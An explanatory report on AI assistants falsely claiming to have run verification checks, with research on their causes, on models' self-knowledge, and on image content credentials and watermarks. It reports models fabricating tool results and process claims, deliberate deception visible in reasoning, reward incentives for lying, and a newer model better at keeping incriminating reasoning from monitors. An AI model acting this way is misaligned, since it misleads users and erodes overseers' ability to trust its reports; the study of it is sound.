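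Developers can also use the status line as an alarm, because a simple program can read it. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was an honest report more than 99.6 percent of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of those responses. In a few cases it wrote FAILED and then gave a false reason for the failure, so the line shows that the check is missing but doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is true.

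### Imitation, harness faults and rewards

Models learn to write from human text, and most people who write about how they verified a photograph really did make the checks they describe. But the text contains only the sentence "I ran it through TinEye", not the search itself, so a model can learn where the sentence fits without learning that it must run a search first.

Copilot's answer looks like a product of this imitation. It had everything that belongs in a verification report, including a photographer's name, but the name was the generic "John Smith". Mike Caulfield, a researcher on online information, told the Tow Center that when things went really wrong, the model was falling back on being "a linguistic engine". Imitation also accounts for o3's claim to have a laptop. A person asked to run code may well use a laptop, but no user will believe that a chatbot owns one, so the claim gains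 the model nothing.

In other cases the harness contributes to the false report. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models simulated tools for tasks such as looking up the weather and managing a calendar. GPT-4o never reported a result when no tool had run, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5 percent of runs and Hermes 3, a small open model, had the highest rate at 42.5 percent. The real rates are probably higher, because Gurram identified these runs with a simple rule that rarely flagged a run wrongly but missed about a third of those that a judging model found.

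After writing an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, a model should stop and wait for the result. But Gurram's harness didn't make models stop, and many went on to write the final answer in the same piece of text. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without carrying out the action. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs with no tool call.

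With the flood picture, such a model would write a request to search for news of the flood, then immediately write that the search had found reports from this week. The harness never ran the search, and the model generated the reports as a likely result. The user sees only the final answer, so they cannot tell that no search took place.

A better harness prevents much of this. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61 percent of runs in Gurram's harness, but in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Still, the harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o called a tool every time in the same harness. The simulated tools don't seem to be responsible. In a pilot with four OpenAI models, the rate of invented results was 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

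The models Gurram studied are now old and the fault is easy to fix, so it is probably much rarer in current products. Still, it shows that a false claim about process may reveal little about the model. Someone who read only the final answers would have thought Qwen2.5-14B far more prone to inventing results than it was with a different harness.

The remaining explanation is that training rewards false claims. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI accepts that a model trained this way may learn to lie about having finished a task, because the lie earns a high score.

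Suppose a grader gives 1 point to an answer that appears fully checked, 0.2 points to one that admits a check is missing, and 0 points to one it catches falsely claiming a check. If the grader catches a fraction *q* of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − *q* points on average, so the model scores higher by making one whenever *q* is below 0.8. A grader that sees only the answer, not the record of tool calls, is unlikely to catch 80% of false claims.

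Gurram has some evidence of how easily graders miss made-up checks. Three people marked a sample of 100 runs by comparing the answers with a written description of each task. Gurram could check the marks for 85 of these runs against the recorded tool calls, and the two disagreed on 18. In eight of the 18, the model had run no tool but described a plausible result, which the graders accepted. An automatic score that looked for matching words did even worse, passing 63.4 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while a strict comparison with the tool records passed 5.6 percent. Training a model on the word-matching score would have done little to reward it for calling the tools.

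These scores were used for evaluation, not training, so they show only that the incentive can exist. A behavior of GPT-5.1 Thinking is stronger evidence that training can create it. The deceptive behaviors OpenAI tracks include one in which that model used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The model is unlikely to have learned this by imitating people, who don't write that way, but a grader that accepted any use of a tool could have encouraged it.

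The confident answers about missing charts also fit the reward explanation. If the chart is always there during training, a guess sometimes scores a point, while "I can't see a chart" never does. These answers became much less common once OpenAI began to reward admissions. This shows that rewards can reduce the behavior, but not that they caused it, since a suitable reward could also suppress a habit learned by imitation.

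All three explanations are probably right about some cases. Hermes 3 is not a reasoning model, and its high rate of false claims suggests that they don't depend on the kind of training that produced o3. The explanations predict different patterns, which would help identify the cause in a new case. If the harness is the cause, false claims should mostly disappear when the same model runs in a better one. If rewards are the cause, the claims should cluster where a grader would give credit for them, such as on coding tasks that the model couldn't finish. If imitation is the cause, some claims should also be pointless, like the one about the laptop.

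Asking the assistant afterwards how it reached an answer adds another source of error. Transluce pointed out that o3 and related models did not keep their chain of thought from one turn of a conversation to the next. Such a model no longer has access to the reasoning behind its last answer, so it may produce a plausible account instead, for much the same reason that it might invent a search.

### Lie or error

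The Tow Center says some of the chatbots "blatantly lied" about their steps. By Saul's definition, a lie requires knowledge and intent. Whether a model can have either is disputed, but researchers can test for something close enough by asking whether the model had access to the information that the check didn't happen, whether it used that information, and whether its claim changed with its incentives.

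Gemini 2.5 Flash's results look like mistakes. It reported every signalled failure honestly and went wrong only when it had to infer that the tool had failed. If it tended to pass off invented values as real, a server error would have been as good an opportunity as a garbled value, and arguably a better one.

o3 is harder to excuse. In OpenAI's broken-tools test, the company disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, and o3 still gave deceptive responses 61 percent of the time. It can hardly have missed all of those failures. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that false process claims from different models can have quite different causes.

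The chain of thought sometimes gives more direct evidence. Halstead and Westover tested o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on requests that it could not carry out. They argue that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done such a task, it is hard to tell whether the claim is a mistake, an attempt to please the user or deliberate deception. They could read o3-mini's reasoning, and they found that certain difficult requests frequently led to intentional deception. If a model writes in its reasoning that it has no image search and then tells the user that it ran one, error is no longer a credible explanation.

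The reverse inference, from a clean chain of thought to an honest mistake, is much weaker because the chain may leave things out. It is also getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Even so, researchers who rely on written reasoning to separate lies from errors will probably find fewer signs of lying in newer models' reasoning, whether or not the models lie less.

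When a model's reasoning doesn't show whether a false claim was an error, researchers could give the same model the record of its run in a fresh conversation and ask whether a reverse image search took place. If it can't tell, the original claim may well have been an error. If it correctly answers no, it could have recognized that its claim was false, though it may not have done so while writing.

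Researchers could also change the chance of getting caught. Suppose a model with no image search tool claims to have done an image search in 30 of 100 answers about pictures, but in only 5 of 100 when its instructions mention that the user can see a log of its tool calls. A model that believed it had searched would have no reason to change its answer. However, mentioning the log might also reduce false claims by reminding the model to check it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could mention a log that only the developer can see, which is an equally good reminder but doesn't let the user catch a false claim.

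The right fix depends on why a model makes false claims. Sethi and colleagues propose that harnesses detect blank or garbled results and turn them into explicit errors before the model sees them. This should work well for a model that errs because its input doesn't show the failure. It would have helped little with o3, which made false claims even when its input included the error code.

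## Whether a model knows which checks it could not make

An assistant can truthfully disclose a missing check only if the model has certain facts right. Suppose a user asks whether a flood photo is real, and the assistant replies, "I couldn't look for earlier copies of this picture, so it may show an old flood." To say this on good grounds, the model needs to know that it has no image search and that nothing else it ran did the same job. It also needs to know that the question calls for such a search, and that without one its answer is uncertain enough to matter to the user.

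| What the model needs to know | In the case of the flood picture | Where it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it has | Is there an image search? | The tool list in its instructions |
| Whether a call succeeded | Did the news search return a usable page? | The tool results in its context, the text it is working from |
| Which checks the claim calls for | Would a careful person look for earlier copies? | Training, or a list from the developer |
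| How likely its answer is to be right without them | How often is it right about such pictures by eye? | Training, and perhaps introspection |

Introspection here means that the model detects something about its own internal state instead of inferring it from text. "Knowing" means only that the model's reports about itself are accurate, and not by luck. Neither definition depends on whether models are conscious.

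### Missing tools and failed calls

A model needs little self-knowledge to know which tools it has, because the harness lists them. It only has to notice what isn't on the list, and the better models of 2026 usually did in the test by Liu and colleagues. Each task in the test has a solvable version and a version that differs in a single respect, such as a missing tool, that should make the model stop or ask. A model passes only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always goes ahead or always refuses scores zero.

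The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of all pairs. But missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem. Models passed 67 percent of those pairs on average, compared with 28 percent for conflicting evidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7 percent. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 completed the solvable version in a pair, it also recognized that the tool was missing from the other version.

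Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, used a different method and got worse results. They ran three strong models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers agreed that over 94 percent of a sample of 283 were impossible. They told the models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5 percent of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 73.9 percent. On long customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99.1 percent.

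These models had the tool list too. They probably failed to connect it to the task, which is harder when the missing tool matters only at the fifth step. A model may therefore answer "Do you have an image search?" correctly and still start on a request that can't succeed without one. Users can't count on hearing about a missing tool at the outset, though the model hasn't yet said anything false and can still report the problem when it gets stuck. Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model cut the rate by about two-thirds.

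Performance also depends on what is missing. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5 did comparatively well, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a necessary tool was missing. Gemini models were notably weaker when the missing item was visual, which is worrying for questions about pictures.

Not every test of missing tools measures disclosure. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026) give full marks to a model that either states that the tool is missing or finds a valid way around the gap. A model might therefore pass if it replaced an image search with a word search without telling the user.

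Models usually detect a failed call when the tool returns an error, but they also miss visible problems. In 74 percent of the cases where Liu and colleagues' models failed to stop for a problem that arose during the work, they had already received a tool result containing the evidence.

### Which checks a claim calls for

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task needed, without letting them carry it out. In one example, a request for the capital of France and today's weather there, a model should know the capital and need a tool only for the weather. They scored each answer by dividing the number of tools in both the model's list and the correct one by the number in either. If a question needs only an image search and the model lists an image search and a metadata reader, the answer scores one half.

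| Kind of task | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Every part needs a tool | 97% | 99% |
| Some parts need a tool | 51% | 86% |
| No part needs a tool | 8% | 94% |

A model can get a near-perfect score in the top row by listing tools whether or not the task calls for them, as Qwen3-235B seems to have done. It scored 98.7 percent there but 8.0 percent when no tool was needed. An assistant with this habit would tell users about missing checks that nobody needed. GPT-5 did much better, with 86 percent on the mixed tasks and 94 percent on those that needed no tool.

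The models were often better at naming the right tools than at using them. On 57 percent of the mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right tools when asked but used a different set when it did the task. Although this is bad for the task, it is encouraging for disclosure, because the model only has to recognize that it skipped a check it should have made.

However, the models in this test had to pick the necessary tools from those on offer. An assistant assessing the flood picture without an image search has to think of that tool unprompted, which the test doesn't measure.

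### How likely the answer is to be right

Research on whether language models can judge their own answers largely starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first American president, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. On a varied set of questions, their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right.

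Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they could answer a question correctly. The estimates worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones. They rose appropriately when the context included relevant source material.

Models that had also been trained on human feedback, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were very poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by making the probabilities less extreme. They divided the log-odds by 2.5, which turns 99 percent into about 86 percent. But an assistant's users don't see these probabilities, only what it writes, such as "I'm fairly sure."

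Two measures describe how good a model's confidence is. Overconfidence is its average stated confidence minus its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the tasks it will pass from those it will fail. Suppose an assistant judges ten pictures by eye:

| Stated confidence | Pictures | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 |

Its average confidence is 85 percent and it is right half the time, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. We can measure discrimination by pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer does in 1, and the two are tied in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 20 out of 25, or 0.8. This score, called AUROC, is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

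If the assistant lowered every estimate by 35 points, its overconfidence would disappear but its discrimination would still be 0.8. If it gave every picture 50 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. With enough test results, a developer can correct general overconfidence from outside, but this kind of adjustment cannot help the assistant identify which of its answers are weak.

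In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

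Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine work contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could fulfill about half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would break even on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would make an average of 50 cents per contract offered. All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing how their earlier attempts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to be more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract, it was declining about half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

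The models made nearly rational decisions given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were wrong. Poor estimates could also undermine a sensible policy on disclosure. An assistant that rates its verdict at 97 percent when such verdicts are right 80 percent of the time will conclude that it need not mention the missing search, even to an editor with a lot to lose. An assistant's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to disclose a gap.

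The last experiment is closest to an assistant working through a series of searches. Ten models tried to repair software in 499 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their estimates at first got better at separating successes from failures. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and by the end their estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

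An assistant may make the same mistake if each word search makes it more confident about the flood picture. But these were programming tasks, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now a year old. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off the models' reasoning so that the models wouldn't solve the task before estimating their chances of solving it.

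People are overconfident too, but they may know their limits better than these models did. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. On self-awareness, which included judging whether they knew how to solve a problem, even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6 percent. That figure probably exaggerates how much better people know their limits, because self-awareness also included recognizing one's own writing, on which people scored 100 percent.

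### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state may contain better information about its limits than its answers do. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six open models attempt tasks without tools and recorded which tasks they failed. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the failures from the network's activity just before it began to answer. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, substantially better than the models managed by reasoning in words about whether they needed a tool. Having to reason first lowered the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.5 to 31.2 percent, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never made a valid call.

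"Already know" may be too strong. The hard tasks included multiplying numbers in the trillions and answering questions about invented people, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize questions that look hard. If the three difficulty levels capture how hard a question looks, that can't be the whole explanation, because the probe scored at least 0.83 within each level. Either way, a developer could use such a signal to trigger a disclosure without relying on the model to state its uncertainty.

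*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a similar result for obscure facts, with a probe that separated known from unknown facts at 0.89 to 0.95. Of the facts that a single sampled answer flagged as unknown, 91 to 97 percent were unknown. But each model lacked between 67 and 93 percent of the facts, depending on the language, so calling every fact unknown would already have been right that often.

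At least 98.8 percent of the models' reasoning about facts they lacked ended in a wrong answer, so more reasoning did not replace looking the facts up. Different models also lacked largely the same facts. A user who doubts one assistant's memory of a flood therefore gains little by asking another, unless the other can search.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) separates questions that nobody can answer from those that have definite answers the model can't reach, such as an event after its cutoff or a value missing from a document. The date of the flood picture is usually the second kind. Answering only "I don't know" would be honest, but it wouldn't tell the user that somebody else could find the date.

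### Introspection or rereading

Suppose the user asks afterwards, "Did you really search for earlier copies?" To answer, the model could reread the conversation, including its tool calls and their results, or it could rely on some internal trace of what it did. Only the second would count as introspection under the definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). That definition requires a model's report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to be something the model could infer from its own earlier output. The report must also rest on an internal representation of that state, which excludes cases where the model merely outputs whatever concept is active.

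Lindsey tested this by recording the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey chose this method because conversation alone can't show whether a model is really introspecting or making up a plausible answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the added concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail.

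In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to draw on its earlier internal state when it explains what it did, and that state can mislead it. If a harness dropped a model's search request, the model might retain a trace of having meant to search and take that as evidence that it had searched.

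Rereading the record is safer for an assistant than introspection, because any competent reader can see from the tool calls whether it ran a search. Other experiments also suggest that models have little special insight into themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading statement into an arithmetic problem. Both models they tested this on predicted that the statement would make no difference, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine attempts out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

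Training improved such predictions, but the improvement was not clear evidence of introspection, because a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' reports about their general tendencies were almost unrelated to their behavior, with an average score of 0.04, where zero means no relation. Giving a model its own track record raised the score to 0.19, but an outside model given the same record scored 0.28.

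If another model can read the record at least as well as the assistant that did the work, that model can report on the work instead. But the record has to be complete, and some harnesses shorten or remove old tool results to save space in long conversations. A model that can no longer see whether it searched should say so, because a missing entry doesn't prove that no search took place.

Even a complete record shows only what the assistant did, not why it reached its conclusion. A model's written reasoning looks like an explanation but may not be one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem in which researchers included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4.

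This also happens without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered "no" to two opposite questions about a pair of places, with a plausible argument each time. Models that reason at length did this less often, but still did it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports other cases, in which the reasoning omits an important part of what drove the decision but contains no false explanation.

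An assistant should be more careful with "I located the flood from the shop sign" than with "I made no image search." The record shows whether it searched, but the assistant may have recognized a church tower and mentioned the sign only because it makes a good explanation. It would be better to write "The sign matches a shop in this town", a claim about the world that the user can check.

### What a model can be held to

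An assistant can't be obliged to report a failure it has no means of knowing about. If it receives a convincing but outdated page, with nothing to show the page's age, it isn't at fault for failing to report that the search went wrong. But a model can see when a tool is missing or a call returns an explicit error message, and the leading models can recognize these problems in most cases. Developers can reasonably require a model to report them now, as long as they also test it on the long tasks where it is most likely to lose track.

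When a model is unsure whether the customary checks were made, failing to report missing checks does much more harm than wrongly reporting them as missing. The editor in the earlier calculation loses 100 by publishing a false picture, and believes what the assistant reports about its checks. If nobody made the checks, the editor gains 15 when the assistant says so. If the checks were made but the assistant reports them as missing, the editor repeats them needlessly and ends up with 4.7 instead of 6.7, a loss of 2.

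Let *q* be the probability that the checks really are missing. If an editor would otherwise assume that somebody made them, reporting them as missing helps on average when 15*q* is greater than 2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 2/17, about 12 percent. If the editor would otherwise check, the opposite claim, "I made these checks and found nothing wrong," gains 2 if it is true and loses 15 if it is false, so it helps on average only when the probability that it is true is above 15/17, about 88 percent.

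An assistant that is unsure whether it searched can truthfully write "I can't confirm that the search worked." A 12 percent chance that it didn't search doesn't justify writing "I didn't search," which would usually be false. By this calculation, uncertainty is a reason to mention a possible gap and a much stronger reason not to claim that a check was done. Imperfect self-knowledge therefore limits what an assistant may assert about its own work more than it limits the duty to disclose.

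It is harder to expect a model to decide which checks a claim needs in general, given how the scores fell on mixed tasks. It is fair to expect this for common requests, such as judging whether a picture is real, where the developer can supply a list of checks. For an unusual request, the assistant can be held only to the checks it thinks of, and it shouldn't suggest that its list is complete.

Of the things a model might report, the probability that its answer is right is the one it can least be held to. An assistant that hasn't looked for earlier copies of a picture can truthfully say so whether that probability is 60 percent or 95 percent. If it does give a number, it would do better to base it on how often assistants have been right about similar pictures, where the developer has measured this, than on how sure the model seems to be.

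## What content credentials and watermarks can show about an image

An assistant that runs a check can still mislead the user by misdescribing the result. This is easy to do with two image checks that take a program only seconds: reading a file's Content Credentials and testing it for a watermark. Both give evidence about provenance, the record of where a file came from, who made it and how people edited it. A user who asks whether the flood picture is real may take either "credentials valid" or "no watermark found" as a yes, but neither result shows that the picture is real.

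### How a signed record works

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. C2PA (2026) defines them in version 2.3 of its technical specification. Version 2.4 followed in April. A C2PA explainer describes the same steps.

If a resident photographs the flooded street with a phone that supports the standard, the camera app writes several assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when the phone took the picture and whether AI was involved. One assertion contains a hash of the picture. Changing any pixel changes the hash, so the record matches only that picture.

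The app then writes a claim, which lists the assertions, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. It attaches a certificate containing the matching public key, which anyone can use to test the signature. An issuing authority vouches in the certificate that the key belongs to a particular company's product. The app may also add a timestamp from an outside service. C2PA calls the whole package a manifest, and uses the name "Content Credentials" for the public. If the resident later crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second manifest, with its own hash and signature, that refers to the first.

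A validator is a program that checks the signature, recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list. C2PA defines three states for a record, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| State | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record follows the rules of the format |
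| Valid | The signature is correct, the record hasn't changed since, and the validator has not found the certificate to be expired or revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list |

People can make their own certificates and sign whatever they like. A record signed this way may be "valid", since it is what that person signed, but it isn't "trusted". C2PA publishes a list of trusted issuers that every validator must include, and validators can add others. Timestamp services have a trust list too, according to a white paper by C2PA (2025).

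Even a trusted record normally identifies the maker of the phone or software, not the person who used it, because C2PA leaves personal identity to optional extensions. So if the flood picture has a trusted record that matches it, the user learns that a program with the phone maker's key signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since.

The record can't show that the scene is genuine. Somebody could point the same phone at a monitor displaying an image of a flood from six years ago, and the phone would sign a photograph dated today. Sony tries to prevent this in its own cameras with its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which includes a check that the subject is three-dimensional and not a flat screen. But a signed photograph of a real flooded street can still have a false caption, such as one that names the wrong town.

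The word "authentic" is also confusing. According to Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*, an AI-generated image counts as authentic if its credentials are valid and describe how it was made. Most people who ask whether a flood picture is authentic mean something else, so an assistant should avoid the word.

### The Nikon revocation

A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera through a firmware update. Early in September the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from another camera onto the memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The Z6III signed the result as its own photo. Horshack did not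 have to break the encryption, and he later used the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service, according to an email to customers that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. It then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service, so the credentials on honest photographers' pictures also stopped counting as proof of provenance.

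Revoking a certificate has no effect unless validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on September 22 that Horshack's forgeries failed validation only if the user turned on a revocation check, which the available tools left off by default. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on one forgery as valid (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). A second validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel's report implies that it had happened by late September.

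Adobe's "valid" resembles a plain "Yes, this is real" from an assistant that has only looked at the picture. It implies that the usual checks were done when one of them was not. The standard allows this because C2PA made the revocation check optional out of concern for privacy. A record counts as valid unless the validator finds that the certificate has been revoked, so a record with a revoked certificate can still count as valid if the validator skips that check.

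An assistant that passes on such a result should therefore know whether its validator checks for revoked certificates. It does not need to mention this for every phone photograph, but for a Z6III picture from the first weeks of Nikon's service, the check could determine whether the image's credentials can be trusted.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found ways to alter a picture's recorded time and location, the two facts a user most wants to know about the flood picture. The signed data doesn't refer to the outside timestamp, so a forger can replace the timestamp without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, so that people can remove them for privacy. When the researchers changed the coordinates in one picture, a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

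Records can also fail without any forgery. A picture from a pilot program by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence yet. That advice seems sound for an editor with a lot to lose. It matters less in a neighborhood chat group, where someone can pass off an old flood as a new one by posting a screenshot, without forging anything.

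### Watermarks

A screenshot loses an image's content credentials but keeps any invisible watermark, because the watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, also usually survives moderate cropping, compression and color changes, but heavy editing may destroy it.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites DeepMind's own tests of a SynthID variant for partner companies. The variant detected 99.72 percent of watermarked images after the most damaging changes tested, at a setting that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unwatermarked images. The next best method detected 83.37 percent. These figures may not apply to the public detector.

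If detectors in everyday use are anywhere near this accurate, a positive result is strong evidence. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them watermarked, a detector that finds 99 percent of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 99 marked pictures and about one unmarked one. About 99 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

But the flag shows only that an AI tool processed the picture, which is less than most people will assume. OpenAI warns that a watermark does not reveal how much its tools changed, or whether a user uploaded the original. If the resident asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of the flood, the brighter version will normally have a watermark, even though the street was under water as shown. Someone could also put a real picture through an AI tool in order to discredit it.

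A watermark contains far less information than a signed record, so C2PA lets the two work together. With what C2PA calls durable credentials, a validator can use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a copy of the record in online storage, even if the record is missing from the file.

### Who adds these marks and who removes them

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to write Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Three years later, some, but not all, cameras and image generators add provenance marks.

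| Product | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Supported Sony cameras | Content Credentials, for still pictures only |
| Google Pixel 10 phones | Content Credentials on every photo from Google's camera app |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Apple's own signature, in a special camera mode |
| ChatGPT's image generator | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Google's current image generators | Content Credentials and SynthID |

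Apple's Reference Image mode does not use C2PA. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the raw data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. Developers quickly objected that someone could use it to photograph a screen. An assistant whose software reads only C2PA records also can't verify Apple's.

Many records disappear before the picture reaches anyone who might check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that "most upload paths" remove them, while *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) attributes this only to some social media sites. Neither phrase gives the share of signed pictures that still have their record when they reach the person checking. That share depends on the platform and on how people send the picture, and it is close to zero for screenshots, so a single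 average would be of limited use.

People also have honest reasons to remove a record. In Techdirt, Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to anonymously send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name and email address when she installed it.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. OpenAI and several other companies have signed a code of practice on how to do this, and ChatGPT now watermarks its text in the EU. Anthropic has added a text watermark for the same reason. The code of practice exempts snippets of computer code and texts of less than about 150 words.

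California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio but not text. As amended in 2025, it requires large AI providers to embed marks in what their systems generate and offer a free tool for detecting them, starting August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from what people post, where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, camera makers must give users the option to mark what they capture.

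The platform rule is the most useful of these for checking pictures, because it should raise the retention rate. It won't help with screenshots or with generators whose makers ignore the law.

### Which assistants can read them

A mark helps only if the assistant has a program that can read it, and the readers differ in whose marks they recognize.

| Reader | Content Credentials | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|
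| Gemini | Version 2.2 and later, from products that C2PA has certified | SynthID, from Google's tools only |
| Google's SynthID Detector site | No | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's | SynthID, from OpenAI's tools only |
| Claude, without added tools | No | No |

Gemini is the clearest example of an assistant that can check for both content credentials and watermarks within a conversation. It accepts images, video and audio up to 100 megabytes. Google says the credential check works on the web and in the Android app, and will come to the iPhone app later. 9to5Google reports that Google's search tools Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search can also read credentials. OpenAI's page accepts images, audio files and PDFs. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models are due to join those of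 the four companies on the detector site "soon".

Gemini can describe an image's credentials as invalid because somebody tampered with the file, but also because the record follows an older version of the standard, comes from a product that C2PA hasn't certified, or contains a software error. An assistant that reported "invalid" as "somebody has altered this picture" would often accuse an innocent photographer. Gemini also can't use records in online storage, so it can't use a durable credential that has lost its embedded copy.

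According to OpenAI, its programming interface gives "detected" as the main result for credentials only if a valid or trusted record names OpenAI as the issuer and lists an AI-generation step. A press photograph with a trusted record from a Sony camera therefore comes back as "not_detected". The response can include the record's state and issuer in separate fields, but if a developer passes only the main result to the model, the model would report that a properly signed photograph has no credentials.

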